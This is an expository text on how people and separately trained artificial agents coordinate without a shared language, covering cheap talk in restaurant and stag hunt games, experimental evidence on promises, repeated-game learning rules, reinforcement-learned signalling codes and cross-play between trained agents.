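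A common history can distinguish signals or actions that would otherwise be alike. If Susan and Roberto grew up in the same town, their names for its restaurants are neither private nor random. If they play repeatedly and see each other's choices, as in Haller and Crawford's model, past successes can distinguish actions that were alike at the start. History also matters within a conversation. Once Artemis has said "blip" and Calliope has said "blop", repeating her own word is a different act for each of them from switching to the other's. This is why the stag hunt derivation allows only one round.

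| Way out | Assumption it drops in the restaurant game | Assumption it drops in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| **A message that resembles or points at an action** | Nothing said depends on which restaurant is which | The messages are interchangeable |
| **Unequal payoffs** | The restaurants are equally good | None, since the payoffs already differ |
| **Unequal message costs** | None, since a cheap word still names no restaurant | The messages are interchangeable |
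| **A common history** | The names are private and random, or the players meet only once | The messages are interchangeable, or there is only one round |

These ways out make coordination possible but don't always determine what the players will do. When one of four objects differs from the rest, Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics find three recommendations that respect the symmetries. Players can take the odd object, choose at random among the other three, or randomise over all four in proportions that make every object equally attractive. To choose among these recommendations, the players need a shared rule, which Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics call a meta-norm, such as taking the one that gives both players the highest payoff.

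Goyal and Janssen raise the same objection to Haller and Crawford's model. Two players who have coordinated on an action can keep playing it or alternate between two actions, and both plans are equally good. Unless one plan stands out to both players, they can again fail to coordinate, so the model moves the coordination problem back a stage. Goyal and Janssen add in a note that knowing both languages is not enough. If Susan and Roberto both speak English and Greek, and each knows that the other does, they still have to work out which language the other is using, because "ne" means "yes" only in Greek. They conclude that some conventions must already exist for us to explain how others emerge.

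### Do people ever meet without any of these?

Defenders of cheap talk can reply that real people almost never satisfy the assumptions. Strangers without a common language can still point, nod and draw. Schelling's subjects often did much better than chance on problems they had never seen before, without communicating. A shared history need not be real. In one of Lewis's examples, I tell you a story about people who lost each other in the subway and met again at Charles Street. If we lose each other the next day, we may both go to Charles Street, even if neither of us believed the story.

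Talk can also extend what little the players share. Blume's *Coordination and learning with a partial language* shows that people can use language to say new things about new circumstances if its structure is common knowledge. This is possible even when the structure is consistent with their having started without a common language.

The reply seems right about people. Complete symmetry is an idealisation, and nobody should predict from it that two tourists will fail to find each other. Separately trained artificial agents, like those for which *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* was written, can come much closer to complete symmetry. But the reply also changes the explanation of why talk works. If Susan and Roberto meet because she pointed at Eatery 2, they succeed partly because they both see the street and both take a pointed finger as a suggestion. Costless messages let them use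 what they already share, and the two derivations show how little such messages achieve when the relevant part of it is missing.

Sharing a language is also a matter of degree, which is how Blume, in *Meaning in Communication Games*, approaches it. A simple calculation shows that the degree matters more in some games than in others. Suppose that with probability *r* Roberto knows Susan's code, and that otherwise her word leads him to a restaurant at random. They meet with probability

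*r* + (1 − *r*)/3.

Any chance of understanding helps them. If *r* is one half, they meet two times in three.

Now suppose that with probability *r* Artemis and Calliope share a code in which "blip" means stag and "blop" means rabbit, and that Artemis uses it honestly. Otherwise she picks one of the two words at random. If Calliope thought stag and rabbit equally likely beforehand, then after hearing "blip" she puts the probability of stag at

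*r* + (1 − *r*)/2.

Her estimate reaches 7/8 only if *r*, the probability of a shared code, is at least 3/4. If *r* is 1/2, her estimate rises from 1/2 to 3/4, so she still hunts rabbits.

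## Experiments on whether people believe promises in a stag hunt

Economists have tested whether Aumann or Farrell and Rabin were right about the stag hunt by paying volunteers to play it with and without a round of messages. In every stag hunt experiment in Agranov's survey, players chose their messages from a short list that named the actions. In one, they completed the sentence "I INTEND TO CHOOSE" with a 1 or a 2. Because everyone knew what each message meant, these experiments test whether people believe a promise, but can't show whether two people with no common language would come to understand one.

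Players saw only neutral labels such as numbers or letters. In terms of stag and rabbits, the main payoffs were:

| Payoffs | Both hunt stag | Hunts stag alone | Hunts rabbits while partner hunts stag | Both hunt rabbits | Confidence needed to hunt stag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe rabbits** | 1,000 | 0 | 800 | 800 | 80% |
| **Rewarded lies** | 1,000 | 0 | 900 | 700 | 87.5% |
| **Penalised lies** | 1,000 | 0 | 700 | 900 | 75% |
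| **Rewarded lies (Charness)** | 90 | 50, 10 or 0 | 80 | 70 | 67%, 86% or 87.5% |

With safe rabbits, a rabbit hunter gains nothing from falsely promising to hunt stag, so Aumann's objection doesn't apply. With rewarded lies, as in Aumann's own game, she earns more if her partner believes her. With penalised lies, she earns less if her partner believes her.

### When both players make promises

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in coordination games*, used the safe-rabbit payoffs and had subjects play 22 rounds. In the last 11 rounds, according to Charness, no pair reached stag-stag without messages, 53 per cent did when one player could announce an intention, and 90 per cent did when both announced at the same time. One-way messages had worked better in the first 11 rounds, when 65 per cent of pairs reached stag-stag, compared with 10 per cent without messages.

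Clark and colleagues then compared two versions of the stag hunt. In one, a player who hunts rabbit earns the same whatever the partner does. In the other, a player who hunts rabbit earns more if the partner hunts stag, and so can gain by falsely promising to hunt stag. They ran eight sessions of 20 people each at the University of Manchester, and each subject played ten rounds against ten different partners. In half of the sessions, both players announced an intention before choosing.

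When hunting rabbit was safe, talk raised the share of pairs reaching stag-stag from 2 to 70 per cent. When the payoffs rewarded lying, talk raised it only from 5.5 to 18.5 per cent. People announced stag about equally often under both sets of payoffs (85.5 and 81 per cent of the time), but they kept their word less often when lying was rewarded. With safe rabbits, both players hunted stag on 137 of the 148 occasions when both had promised to. With rewarded lies, both hunted stag on only 32 of 130 such occasions.

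The promise still carried some information when lying was profitable. When a player announced stag, her partner hunted stag 50 per cent of the time if he had also announced stag and 30 per cent of the time if he had announced rabbits. Aumann's claim that the promise conveys nothing is therefore too strong. But a player needed to be 87.5 per cent sure that her partner would hunt stag before it made sense to do the same, so Aumann's practical conclusion was correct for these players. Clark and colleagues calculate that the most profitable policy in these sessions was to announce stag and hunt rabbits.

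Talk also left more people hunting stag alone, which happened in 47 per cent of pairs with messages and 27 per cent without. These frequencies imply that talk slightly reduced average earnings, from about 649 to 638 points a round. With safe rabbits, talk raised average earnings from 684 to 886 points.

### Honest talk that settles on rabbits

Penalising lies did not lead most players to hunt stag, which suggests that the reward for lying was not the only obstacle. Clark and colleagues ran two more sessions with the payoffs that penalised lying, one with messages and one without. Without messages, nobody hunted stag after the sixth round. With messages, players kept 21 of 22 agreements to hunt rabbits and 18 of 25 agreements to hunt stag. But only about half of all announcements were for stag, and most players settled on rabbits.

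Players had little reason to announce stag, because hunting rabbits together paid 900 out of a possible 1,000. Clark and colleagues estimate that announcing stag would have been the better choice only if hunting rabbits together had paid less than about 850. Players can therefore believe each other and still use talk to agree on the worse equilibrium.

McDaniel (2011), in *Coordination in games with incomplete information*, added uncertainty about the game itself. In each round, one player knew whether the payoffs formed a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, and the other knew only which game was 70 per cent likely. The informed player could send a message, but benefited from it only in the version of the experiment where hunting stag was less risky. Lying in the stag hunt was also unprofitable in that version, so the experiment can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of credibility.

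### One written promise

Charness's experiment in Barcelona produced much more trust. In each round, one randomly chosen member of each pair marked a slip in Catalan to show their intended action. The other member read it, and then both chose. Subjects played ten rounds and changed partners within groups of six.

In all three versions of the game, a rabbit hunter gained by falsely announcing stag if the other player believed it. A lone stag hunter received 50, 10 or 0 pesetas, depending on the version. Both players hunted stag in 21, 13 and 17 per cent of pairs, respectively, without messages, and in 84, 88 and 86 per cent with them. Senders announced stag 95 per cent of the time.

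In the version where a lone stag hunter gets 0, senders promised to hunt stag 89 times and kept the promise 79 times, or 89 per cent of the time. Listeners earn more on average by trusting such promises only if senders keep more than 87.5 per cent of them, so two more broken promises would have made trust a mistake. Listeners hunted stag after 85 of the 89 promises.

Charness tested whether people simply felt bound by what they had written. He gave other subjects a prisoner's dilemma in which each player earned 90 if both cooperated, 70 if neither did, and 120 for defecting against a partner who cooperated. Senders promised to cooperate 71 times out of 90 but cooperated only seven times. Most receivers ignored the promises. People were willing to break a written promise when doing so earned them enough extra, whatever their partner did.

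He also tested Farrell's view that the order of speaking and choosing matters. In the version where a lone stag hunter gets 10, senders chose an action before they received the message form, and everyone knew this. Only 38 per cent of pairs reached stag-stag, compared with 88 per cent when the message came first.

In this treatment, senders had chosen rabbits 95 times out of 180, and 63 of those times they announced stag. A third of the rabbit hunters therefore told the truth although a successful lie would have earned them more. This supports Farrell and Rabin's doubt that people lie whenever lying pays, but there was far too little honesty to make the promise reliable. Senders who had chosen stag announced it 84 times, and a listener needed to be 6/7 sure, so the promise was worth believing only if no more than 14 of the rabbit hunters lied:

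84 / (84 + 14) = 6/7.

The average hides large differences between groups. Two of the six groups hunted stag almost every time, two quickly settled on rabbits, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. When Charness counted each group as a single observation, the results differed significantly from those with the message first, but not from those without messages.

### Why Manchester and Barcelona differ

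With rewarded lies, talk led 18.5 per cent of pairs to stag-stag in Manchester and 86 per cent in Barcelona. Charness reran his own procedure with the Manchester payoffs to see if they explained the gap. Senders promised stag all 120 times, and 84 per cent of pairs reached stag-stag, so the payoffs alone don't explain it. He also reran the safe-rabbit payoffs. These are the shares of pairs that reached stag-stag in the three studies:

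| Who announces an intention | Safe rabbits | Rewarded lies |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 0% (Cooper and colleagues), 2% (Clark and colleagues) | 5.5% (Clark and colleagues), 13–21% (Charness) |
| **One player** | 53% (Cooper and colleagues), 72% (Charness) | 84–88% (Charness) |
| **Both players** | 90% (Cooper and colleagues), 70% (Clark and colleagues) | 18.5% (Clark and colleagues) |

Announcements by both players worked well only when lying brought no reward. Announcements by one player worked under both sets of payoffs, and in Barcelona they worked better when lying was rewarded. Charness attributes this to what senders announced. When lying brought no reward, senders who preferred rabbits lost nothing by admitting it, and 20 of 120 announcements were for rabbits. When lying was rewarded, almost everyone announced stag, and most of them then hunted it. The incentive to lie, which Aumann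 thought would make the promise worthless, may have helped by getting nearly everyone to make it.

Charness suggests three possible reasons why his results differ from those in Manchester, but draws no firm conclusion. Players may find it harder to interpret two simultaneous promises than one. A handwritten note may be more convincing than a message on a computer screen, although his prisoner's dilemma shows that writing alone is not enough. Students in the two cities may also have differed in whether they expected others to believe them.

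Ellingsen and Östling's level-k model predicts a difference between one and two speakers, but in the opposite direction. A level-1 player thinks that her partner acts at random and announces his action honestly. If she is the only speaker, she hunts rabbits, the better choice against a random partner, and says so. A player who reasons further says "stag" and hunts it, expecting the listener to follow. If a share *q* of players are level-1 and the rest reason further, one-way talk leads to stag-stag with probability

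1 − *q*.

When both speak, a level-1 player announces an action at random and does what her partner's message suggests. Only a pair of level-1 players can then miss stag-stag, and even they reach it one time in four by luck. The probability is therefore

1 − (3/4)*q*².

The 53 per cent that Cooper and colleagues observed with one speaker implies that *q* is 0.47. The model then predicts 83 per cent with two speakers, fairly close to the 90 per cent they observed. But it can't explain the Manchester result with rewarded lies. Even if every player were level-1, a quarter of the pairs would reach stag-stag, but only 18.5 per cent did. The model also makes the same prediction whether or not lies are rewarded, because none of its players try to exploit a trusting partner. Ellingsen and Östling point out that the model describes how people play a game for the first time, while most experiments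 average over many rounds.

Burton, Loomes and Sefton (2005), in *Communication and Efficiency in Coordination Game Experiments*, compared one and two speakers in one study. Ellingsen and Östling report that 52 per cent of pairs reached stag-stag with one speaker and 34 per cent with two. Most players announced stag and hunted it if their partner announced it too. But a significant minority misrepresented their intentions, and in some sessions with such players, people came to promise stag and hunt rabbits, as Aumann would expect.

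The confidence a listener needs before acting on a promise may explain why some groups become trusting and others don't. If players in Aumann's game keep nine promises in ten, those who believe promises earn more than those who don't and have reason to continue. If they keep eight in ten, believers earn less on average and eventually stop. Senders in Barcelona kept promises just often enough for believers to earn more, while those in Manchester fell well short, so modest differences in initial trust could have grown with experience. Bad luck in one group probably doesn't explain the Manchester result, because the two sessions with talk and rewarded lies, held in 1994 and 1996, gave similar results.

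Later evidence supports the distinction between one and two speakers. Agranov concludes in a survey that one-way messages are highly effective in stag hunts where both players have the same payoffs, while results with two-way messages vary more across studies. The benefit also depends on how well people do without talk. Ellingsen and Östling report that in a stag hunt experiment John Duffy and Nick Feltovich published in 2002, 61 per cent of pairs reached stag-stag without messages and 84 per cent did with one-way messages.

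Agranov also describes her own 2024 experiment, in which she changed the payoffs so that only one player gained from moving to the efficient equilibrium. Talk then had little effect. A listener who gains nothing from stag-stag has no reason to take the risk, even if the promise is clear and sincere.

Ellingsen, Östling and Wengström (2018, *How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?*) removed the influence of experience by testing one-way messages in eight different games that each pair played only once. Messages significantly affected both beliefs and behaviour, and senders used them to deceive as well as to coordinate. Equilibrium theory and models of limited reasoning together explained many of the patterns, but the senders' more sophisticated choices were hard to reconcile with either. People can therefore respond to promises without first learning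 that others keep them.

### Promises in a group of nine

When several people must cooperate, each has to believe the promises of all the others. *The effects of costless pre-play communication* (Blume and Ortmann, 2007) tests this in a minimum-effort game, which extends the stag hunt to larger groups. Nine players each choose an effort from 1 to 7. Each receives 60 cents plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. If all choose 7, each earns $1.30, and if all choose 1, each earns $0.70. A player who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 earns only $0.10.

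Suppose everyone chooses either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is worthwhile only if the chance that all eight others choose 7 is at least one half. If they choose independently, each must be at least about 92 per cent likely to choose 7, because 0.92 to the power of eight is about one half.

Groups played eight rounds. In some sessions, every player announced a number before each round, and everyone saw how many players had announced each number. A majority of players ended up choosing 7 in six of the eight sessions with announcements and in none of the four without them.

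Messages barely affected the first round, in which about 80 per cent of players chose 7 with or without them. In three of the four silent sessions, one player chose 1 in the first round, and the others quickly reduced their effort. Talk mainly helped groups avoid or recover from this decline, possibly because players could use each round of announcements to propose a better outcome.

Blume and Ortmann also ran a median-effort game, in which payoffs depend on the middle effort instead of the lowest, so one person's low effort makes no difference if the others choose 7. Messages also come closer to being self-signaling in this game, because a player planning a middling effort doesn't want to persuade everyone to choose 7, as she would in the minimum-effort game. With messages, seven of eight median sessions ended with a majority choosing 7, compared with two of eight without them.

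Blume and Ortmann conclude that players relied mainly on messages being self-committing, since talk helped in both games. The results mostly support Farrell's 1988 view that self-commitment is enough. But in the two minimum-effort sessions where talk failed, many players announced 7 and chose a lower effort, while others announced 1 and chose it. Average earnings in one session with messages were $3.90, lower than in any of the four sessions without messages.

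Blume and Ortmann think the messages' meaning can deteriorate in such a group until players can no longer use them to negotiate. The players still knew which effort the number 7 named, but they could no longer predict from it what anyone would do.

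## Building a shared code through repeated interaction

Blume and Ortmann's players started with shared names for every effort level. Susan and Roberto have only private names for equally good restaurants, so talking before their first dinner doesn't help them. But if they eat out every night and each learns afterwards where the other went, they can tell the restaurants apart by where each of them went the night before.

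### How long the first meeting takes

In Haller and Crawford's repeated game, the players see each other's past choices but can't talk, and the symmetry constraint makes them follow the same rule.

Suppose the town has two restaurants, and Susan and Roberto go to different ones on the first night. Each can now describe the restaurants as "the one I chose" and "the one you chose". But any rule that doesn't involve randomising makes them both stay or both switch, so they miss each other again. The best they can do is toss a coin every night. They then meet with probability 1/2 each night, and take two nights on average to meet for the first time.

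With three restaurants, they meet on the first night with probability 1/3. If they miss each other, there is exactly one restaurant that neither of them chose, and both go there the next night. On average, the first meeting takes

(1/3 × 1) + (2/3 × 2) = 5/3

nights. The third restaurant makes a meeting on the first night less likely, but it shortens the average wait because a miss leaves one place that both players can identify.

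Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021), in *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, solved this problem for any number of equally good choices, assuming that play stops at the first match. The best rule is usually one of two:

- **Elimination** (they call it loop avoidance). The players go only to places that neither has tried.
- **Wait or move.** After missing each other on the first night, each player tosses a coin every night to choose between their own first choice and their partner's.

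Under wait-or-move, the players need two more nights on average if they miss each other on the first. With *K* restaurants, the average is therefore

1 + 2(1 − 1/*K*) = 3 − 2/*K*.

| Equally good restaurants | Chance of meeting on the first night | Average nights to first meeting, under the best rule | Night by which they can be certain to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 50% | 2 | None |
| **3** | 33% | 1.67 | 2nd |
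| **4** | 25% | 2.5 | None |
| **5** | 20% | 2.33 | 3rd |
| **6** | 17% | 2.67 | None |
| **7** | 14% | 2.71 | 4th |
| **100** | 1% | 2.98 | None |

Each failed night of elimination rules out two restaurants, so if the number of restaurants is odd, players who keep missing each other are eventually left with one they can both identify. With seven restaurants, elimination guarantees a meeting by the fourth night but takes three nights on average, compared with 2.71 for wait-or-move. With an even number, no rule can guarantee a meeting.

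Blume and Gneezy (2000), in *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games*, found evidence of optimal learning when they limited the task's cognitive demands and the information players had. But players did not always use the best rule, even when there was only one, and irrelevant information or a more complex task could hinder them. The averages in the table are therefore what two careful reasoners could achieve, and ordinary diners may take longer.

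Talk becomes useful after the first night. Suppose that Susan and Roberto share a language apart from the restaurants' names, and that she can speak to him before the second dinner. If they missed each other, she can say, "Let's both go where you went last night." They then meet on the first night with probability 1/*K* and otherwise on the second, which takes

2 − 1/*K*

nights on average. With 100 restaurants, one sentence reduces the average from 2.98 nights to 1.99. With three restaurants it saves nothing, because elimination already guarantees a meeting on the second night. Before the first dinner, the sentence would have been useless, because "where you went last night" would not have referred to anything.

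### What a successful meeting proves

Goyal and Janssen objected that, with two restaurants, players who have met once still have to choose between returning to the same restaurant and alternating. With three restaurants, if Susan and Roberto meet on the first night, returning is the only safe plan because they still can't tell the other two apart. Goyal and Janssen accept that each player could work out the best rule for three actions without help. The same is true for five actions if the players care little enough about future payoffs, but for any other number there are several equally good rules.

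Kuusisto and Rönnholm reply that, except with four choices, there is a single fastest rule for reaching a first match, so rational players should arguably adopt it. Susan and Roberto could use this rule to find each other, but it doesn't cover what to do the night after, because Kuusisto and Rönnholm's game ends when the players meet.

Past failures to meet can also single out more than one possible meeting place. In one of Kuusisto and Rönnholm's examples, with five places, one player tries A and then B while the other tries B and then C. Both can now identify B as the only place they have both visited, but they can also identify A and C, since each player knows who went there. Any of the three would work, and Kuusisto and Rönnholm concede that the players may need a convention to choose one.

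Coordinating is harder for players who can follow any rule. Susan could go to Eatery 1 every night while Roberto goes to Eatery 2, each expecting the other to switch the next night. Goyal and Janssen point out that nothing Susan and Roberto observe rules out this expectation.

In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule eventually predict each other correctly if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some weight to what the other player will actually do. An example based on one of Goyal and Janssen's shows how much this result depends on that condition.

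Suppose that Roberto goes to Eatery 2 every night, but Susan is sure that he will eventually move to Eatery 1 for good. She thinks he will start going there on the first night with probability 2/3, on the second with probability 2/9, on the third with probability 2/27, and so on. Each night he has not yet moved, so she still thinks there is a 2/3 chance that he will be at Eatery 1 that night. She goes there every night, and they never meet.

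Now suppose she gives a 1 per cent chance to him always going to Eatery 2, and reduces the other probabilities in proportion. After four nights of seeing him there, she thinks there is a 63 per cent chance that he will be there on the fifth, so she joins him.

Goyal and Janssen ask why Susan's beliefs would include the rule Roberto follows. She can give positive probability to at most countably many rules, as many as an infinite list can hold, but Roberto has uncountably many possible rules. If she considers only the rules that seem natural to her and he follows one of them, they already share an idea of what is natural. Goyal and Janssen regard this shared idea as a convention, so they think Kalai and Lehrer assume part of what they set out to explain.

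### Searching through a list of possible partners

Computer science offers a partial reply to this objection. A partner that is a computer program can follow only computable rules, and all of those can be numbered.

The computer scientists Oded Goldreich, Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan developed a theory of goal-oriented communication. It concerns agents that want to achieve something together, typically a computation, without first agreeing on a language. Leshno and Sudan (2013) summarise its main idea in *Universal Communication via Robust Coordination*, which is that an agent can learn to communicate with almost any partner if the goal is well defined and the agents can sense progress towards it.

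Leshno and Sudan study this idea in a simpler setting, a repeated coordination game with two actions. Their players can't rely on returning to the same place. For example, two business travellers may dine in a different city each time, so a successful meeting in Denver doesn't tell them where to eat in Salt Lake City. Each traveller follows some rule for choosing between two restaurants in each city and sees afterwards which one the other chose.

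Suppose that Susan knows only that Roberto follows one of the rules on a list, which may be infinite. If none of the rules involves chance, she can search for his as follows:

1. She takes the next rule on the list and skips it if it conflicts with anything Roberto has done so far.
2. If it fits, she works out a way of choosing that would match it permanently after a limited number of misses.
3. She chooses that way until there have been more misses than the rule allows, and then she returns to step 1.

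Susan never moves past Roberto's actual rule, because her choices would match it within the limit. She may settle on a wrong rule earlier, but only if she and Roberto have stopped missing each other, which is all she wants. She doesn't need to know his rule as long as she can tell whether they met.

The search also requires a helpful partner, meaning that Susan could still reach lasting coordination with him no matter what has happened so far. A partner who tosses a coin every night isn't helpful, because nothing she does can keep them matched.

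Even with a helpful partner, the search can take a very long time. Suppose Roberto cooperates only after Susan's choices on ten successive nights match a secret password, and he sets a new password after every failure. If she guesses at random, each attempt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, so she needs 10,240 nights on average. Each night added to the password doubles the average number of attempts. If each new password is ten nights longer than the last, the chance that she ever succeeds is less than one in a thousand.

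This doesn't contradict the result about lists, because the set of all such password rules is too large to list. It does show how long a search can take without good guesses. Susan can shorten it by trying the most likely rules first, but to know which those are, she needs some of the shared background that Goyal and Janssen say learning depends on.

The search can also fail if Roberto is searching too. Suppose both follow the same rule without randomising, but number the two restaurants in opposite order. They then choose different restaurants every night and see the same series of misses, so they never meet. Leshno and Sudan use this example to prove that no such rule can be sure of matching both itself and the same rule with the numbering swapped. They also show that a search without randomising that could match every helpful computable partner would not be computable, so no program could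 carry it out in full.

Leshno and Sudan's solution uses chance to break the symmetry between the players. Depending on a random draw, each player either searches or keeps choosing the same way for a while, and draws again after enough misses. Eventually one player repeats a choice while the other adjusts, or both happen to repeat the same choice, and they stay matched from then on. Leshno and Sudan guarantee that this happens with probability one, but not that it happens as quickly as possible.

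### Learning words by reinforcement

Players can also learn a code without forming any theory of their partner. Suppose every evening one of two restaurants, each equally likely, has a free table, and only Susan knows which. She says "blip" or "blop", and Roberto chooses a restaurant. Both win if he finds the free table. Lewis introduced this kind of signalling game.

*Learning to signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) analysed a simple way to learn in this game. Susan has a box for each restaurant, containing one ball marked "blip" and one marked "blop". Roberto has a box for each word, containing one ball for each restaurant. Every evening, each draws a ball at random from the relevant box and acts on it. If they win, each puts the ball back with another of the same kind. If they lose, they just put the balls back.

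One success makes very little difference. Suppose that they have won once, when Susan said "blip" for Eatery 1. The next evening, their chances of winning are:

- **If Eatery 1 has the table**, (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18, or 61 per cent.
- **If Eatery 2 has the table**, (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 5/12, or 42 per cent.

The average is 51.4 per cent, up from 50 per cent at the start. Roberto is now more likely to take "blip" to mean Eatery 1, but he is also more likely to misunderstand it when Susan means Eatery 2.

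Small gains of this kind accumulate. Argiento and colleagues proved that the share of evenings on which the players win approaches 100 per cent with probability one, and that the two possible codes are equally likely to emerge. The game also has babbling equilibria, but the learning process doesn't settle on one. If chance makes "blip" slightly more common for one restaurant than for the other, further learning tends to widen the difference.

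The proof concerns the long run, but Argiento and colleagues mention a more direct method that real players might use. Susan could pick a code and keep it while Roberto adapts until he understands her. This works without a shared language, but they must already know which of them should adapt.

With more restaurants, reinforcement may never lead to a perfect code. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that the players' chance of winning rises on average and eventually settles, but that it can settle below the maximum. Suppose there are three restaurants and three words, and the players have reached this code:

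| Restaurant with the free table | What Susan says | Where Roberto goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Eatery 1** | "blip" | Eatery 1 or 2 |
| **Eatery 2** | "blip" | Eatery 1 or 2 |
| **Eatery 3** | "blop" or "blup" | Eatery 3 |

They always win when Eatery 3 has the table and win half the time on average when it doesn't, so they win two-thirds of the time overall. They could do better if Susan used "blup" only for Eatery 2. But Roberto has learned to go to Eatery 3 when he hears "blup", so they almost always lose when she tries it for Eatery 2, and she adds no ball for it. The populations in Heller's example got stuck for a similar reason, since every signal already had a use.

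Hu and colleagues call it a synonym when several words refer to one restaurant, and an informational bottleneck when one word refers to several restaurants. They prove that players can end up with any code in which no link between a word and a restaurant is part of both a synonym and a bottleneck. One of their examples is 80 per cent as efficient as a perfect code. They add that most common languages have flaws like these.

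### Codes that people make

People can reason about their partners, so they might do better than players who draw balls from boxes. Selten and Warglien (2007), in *The emergence of simple languages in an experimental coordination game*, tested this with 152 people at the University of Trento. Each person played on a computer with one anonymous partner for at least 60 rounds.

Both players saw the same set of figures, such as a circle containing a dot or a triangle containing a cross. Each player assigned a string of letters to every figure. In each round, the computer chose a sender and a figure at random and sent the sender's string for that figure to the receiver. If the receiver had assigned the same string to that figure, each player earned 10 talers, the currency of the experiment. The sender paid two or three talers per letter. After a failure, the computer showed the receiver which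 figure the sender had meant and showed the sender the receiver's string for it. Both could then change their codes.

Selten and Warglien counted a pair as having a common code if, in the last round, the two players agreed on every figure that had come up. Of the pairs with plenty of letters, 28 of 57 succeeded, compared with 5 of the 19 pairs that had only two letters at first and three later. The evidence for an effect of the number of letters is fairly weak (p = 0.07), but even with plenty of letters, about half of the pairs failed.

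Pairs did better when one player led and the other followed. If both players adopt the other's string after a failure, they swap strings and still disagree. When only one of them changes, every change brings the codes closer. The rules didn't assign these roles, so pairs had to arrive at them by themselves.

This was a favourable setting for making a code. The players wanted the same thing, knew the same letters and received detailed feedback after every failure. They probably also had similar habits for describing shapes. Selten and Warglien contrast their results with an experiment by Bruno Galantucci (2005), in which ten pairs developed graphical signs to cooperate in a video game, apparently with a high rate of success. Galantucci's players could send signs free of charge and had fewer restrictions on how they communicated, so the difference between the studies doesn't have one clear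 cause.

Structure can reduce the feedback players need. Suppose there are nine figures, formed from three shapes and three inserts, and nine two-letter strings to name them. If any string could stand for any figure, a player would need to see eight pairings before working out the ninth by elimination. Now suppose both players know that the first letter stands for the shape and the second for the insert, with three possible letters in each position. If one string turns out to mean a circle with a dot and another a square with a cross, the player knows two letters of each kind and can work out the third, so two observations are enough to learn the names of all nine figures.

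Blume's partial languages rely on this kind of shared structure. *A Learning-Efficiency Explanation of Structure in Language* (2004) derives that structure. In the paper, an optimal grammar lets players learn the language from the fewest observations when they cannot tell symbols or objects apart in advance.

Selten and Warglien's results are consistent with this account. In the main version of the game, players saw the same figures repeatedly, and arbitrary codes often did better than structured ones. In another version, pairs first learned the basic features and then had to communicate about 36 new combinations of shape, insert and colour. Each combination came up only once, so pairs could not learn a separate string for each figure from feedback. Five of the 17 pairs developed a code with a separate symbol for each feature. Each of these five earned more than any of the other 12, and they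 averaged 635 talers compared with 211.

Structured codes were also easier to extend. When new figures appeared in the main version, all five pairs with a structured code kept it and added to it, while all five pairs whose codes followed some other pattern abandoned them. But most pairs in the version with new combinations never found a structured code, although everyone knew what was coming. Knowing the structure greatly reduces how much partners have to learn, but partners who don't know it must each find the same structure on their own.

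### Feedback before play

Every method so far depends on seeing what happens after someone acts. Susan and Roberto each see where the other went or whether they won, and Selten and Warglien's players learn which figure a string stood for. The urn models need the least information, since the players learn only whether they succeeded. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) also uses an urn model, in which the receiver has to learn what the signals mean from rewards over repeated rounds. Leshno and Sudan say that communicating a meaningful message in a single encounter is by definition impossible without any prior agreement.

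A rehearsal could provide feedback before the real game. Susan and Roberto could each drive to a restaurant in the afternoon, see where the other went, and agree to meet for dinner at one of the two. The rehearsal would cost them only the petrol and wouldn't bind either of them. But driving to a restaurant identifies it directly, as pointing does, so they would no longer be relying on words alone.

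Players can also lose more by testing an unfamiliar word in the stag hunt than in the restaurant game, where Susan and Roberto lose nothing because they would otherwise have been guessing. Suppose that Artemis and Calliope usually hunt rabbits together and get 7 points each. If Artemis says "blip" and Calliope tests whether it means stag, she gets 0 when she is wrong. When she is right and they go on to hunt stag together, she gains only 2 points a day over hunting rabbits. She therefore needs four successful stag hunts to make up for one failed test, and if they will hunt together only three more times, she would have done better to stay with rabbits.

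## Artificial agents that learn their own signals separately

Selten and Warglien's players used their code only with the partner who had helped make it. Researchers who train artificial agents can let many pairs each develop a code and then match agents from different pairs.

The agents are computer programs, usually neural networks, that learn by reinforcement, much as the urn players did. A training run is one learning process from start to finish. Runs of the same program often differ only in the random numbers they use.

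In self-play, researchers test an agent with the partner it trained with, and in cross-play, with a partner from a separate training run. An agent that does well in cross-play without first practicing with its new partner has achieved zero-shot coordination. Agents in these experiments generally share one reward, so a sender gains nothing by lying. The experiments therefore test only whether strangers understand each other.

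### Two runs, two codes

In the game with one free table, reinforcement leads Susan and Roberto to either of two perfect codes. Suppose that "blip" came to mean Eatery 1 in one run and Eatery 2 in another. These are the shares of evenings on which each combination finds the table:

| | Roberto from run 1 | Roberto from run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Susan from run 1** | 100% | 0% |
| **Susan from run 2** | 0% | 100% |

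Self-play always succeeds in both runs, and cross-play always fails. If both runs had produced the same code, every cell would show 100 per cent. Two runs produce the same code half the time, so the average cross-play score over many runs is 50 per cent, which Roberto could get by guessing. With five restaurants and five words there are 120 perfect codes, and agents from different runs meet at the same restaurant one evening in five on average.

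Two agents that learned their signals separately can do worse together than if they had guessed. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) give the example of two chess players who each get 1 if they choose the same greeting and −1 if they don't. If one pair has learned to shake hands and another to bump fists, players score 1 with their own partner (self-play) but −1 with a player from the other pair (cross-play). Players who chose between the two greetings at random would average 0.

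*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) reports that messages raised the success rate of trained networks by about 0.29 within ten separate runs. When a sender from one run was paired with a receiver from another, the average gain across all 90 pairings was 0.001. In 51 of these pairings, messages made the result worse because the receiver misinterpreted a word.

### Signals that take effort

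Signals that take unequal effort can help Susan and Roberto if one restaurant has the free table more often than the other. Suppose Eatery 1 has it two evenings in three, a whistle takes one unit of effort, and silence takes none. The average effort is 1/3 if silence means Eatery 1 and 2/3 if silence means Eatery 2. Both codes always lead them to the table, but the first takes less effort, so strangers who look for the best code will both choose it.

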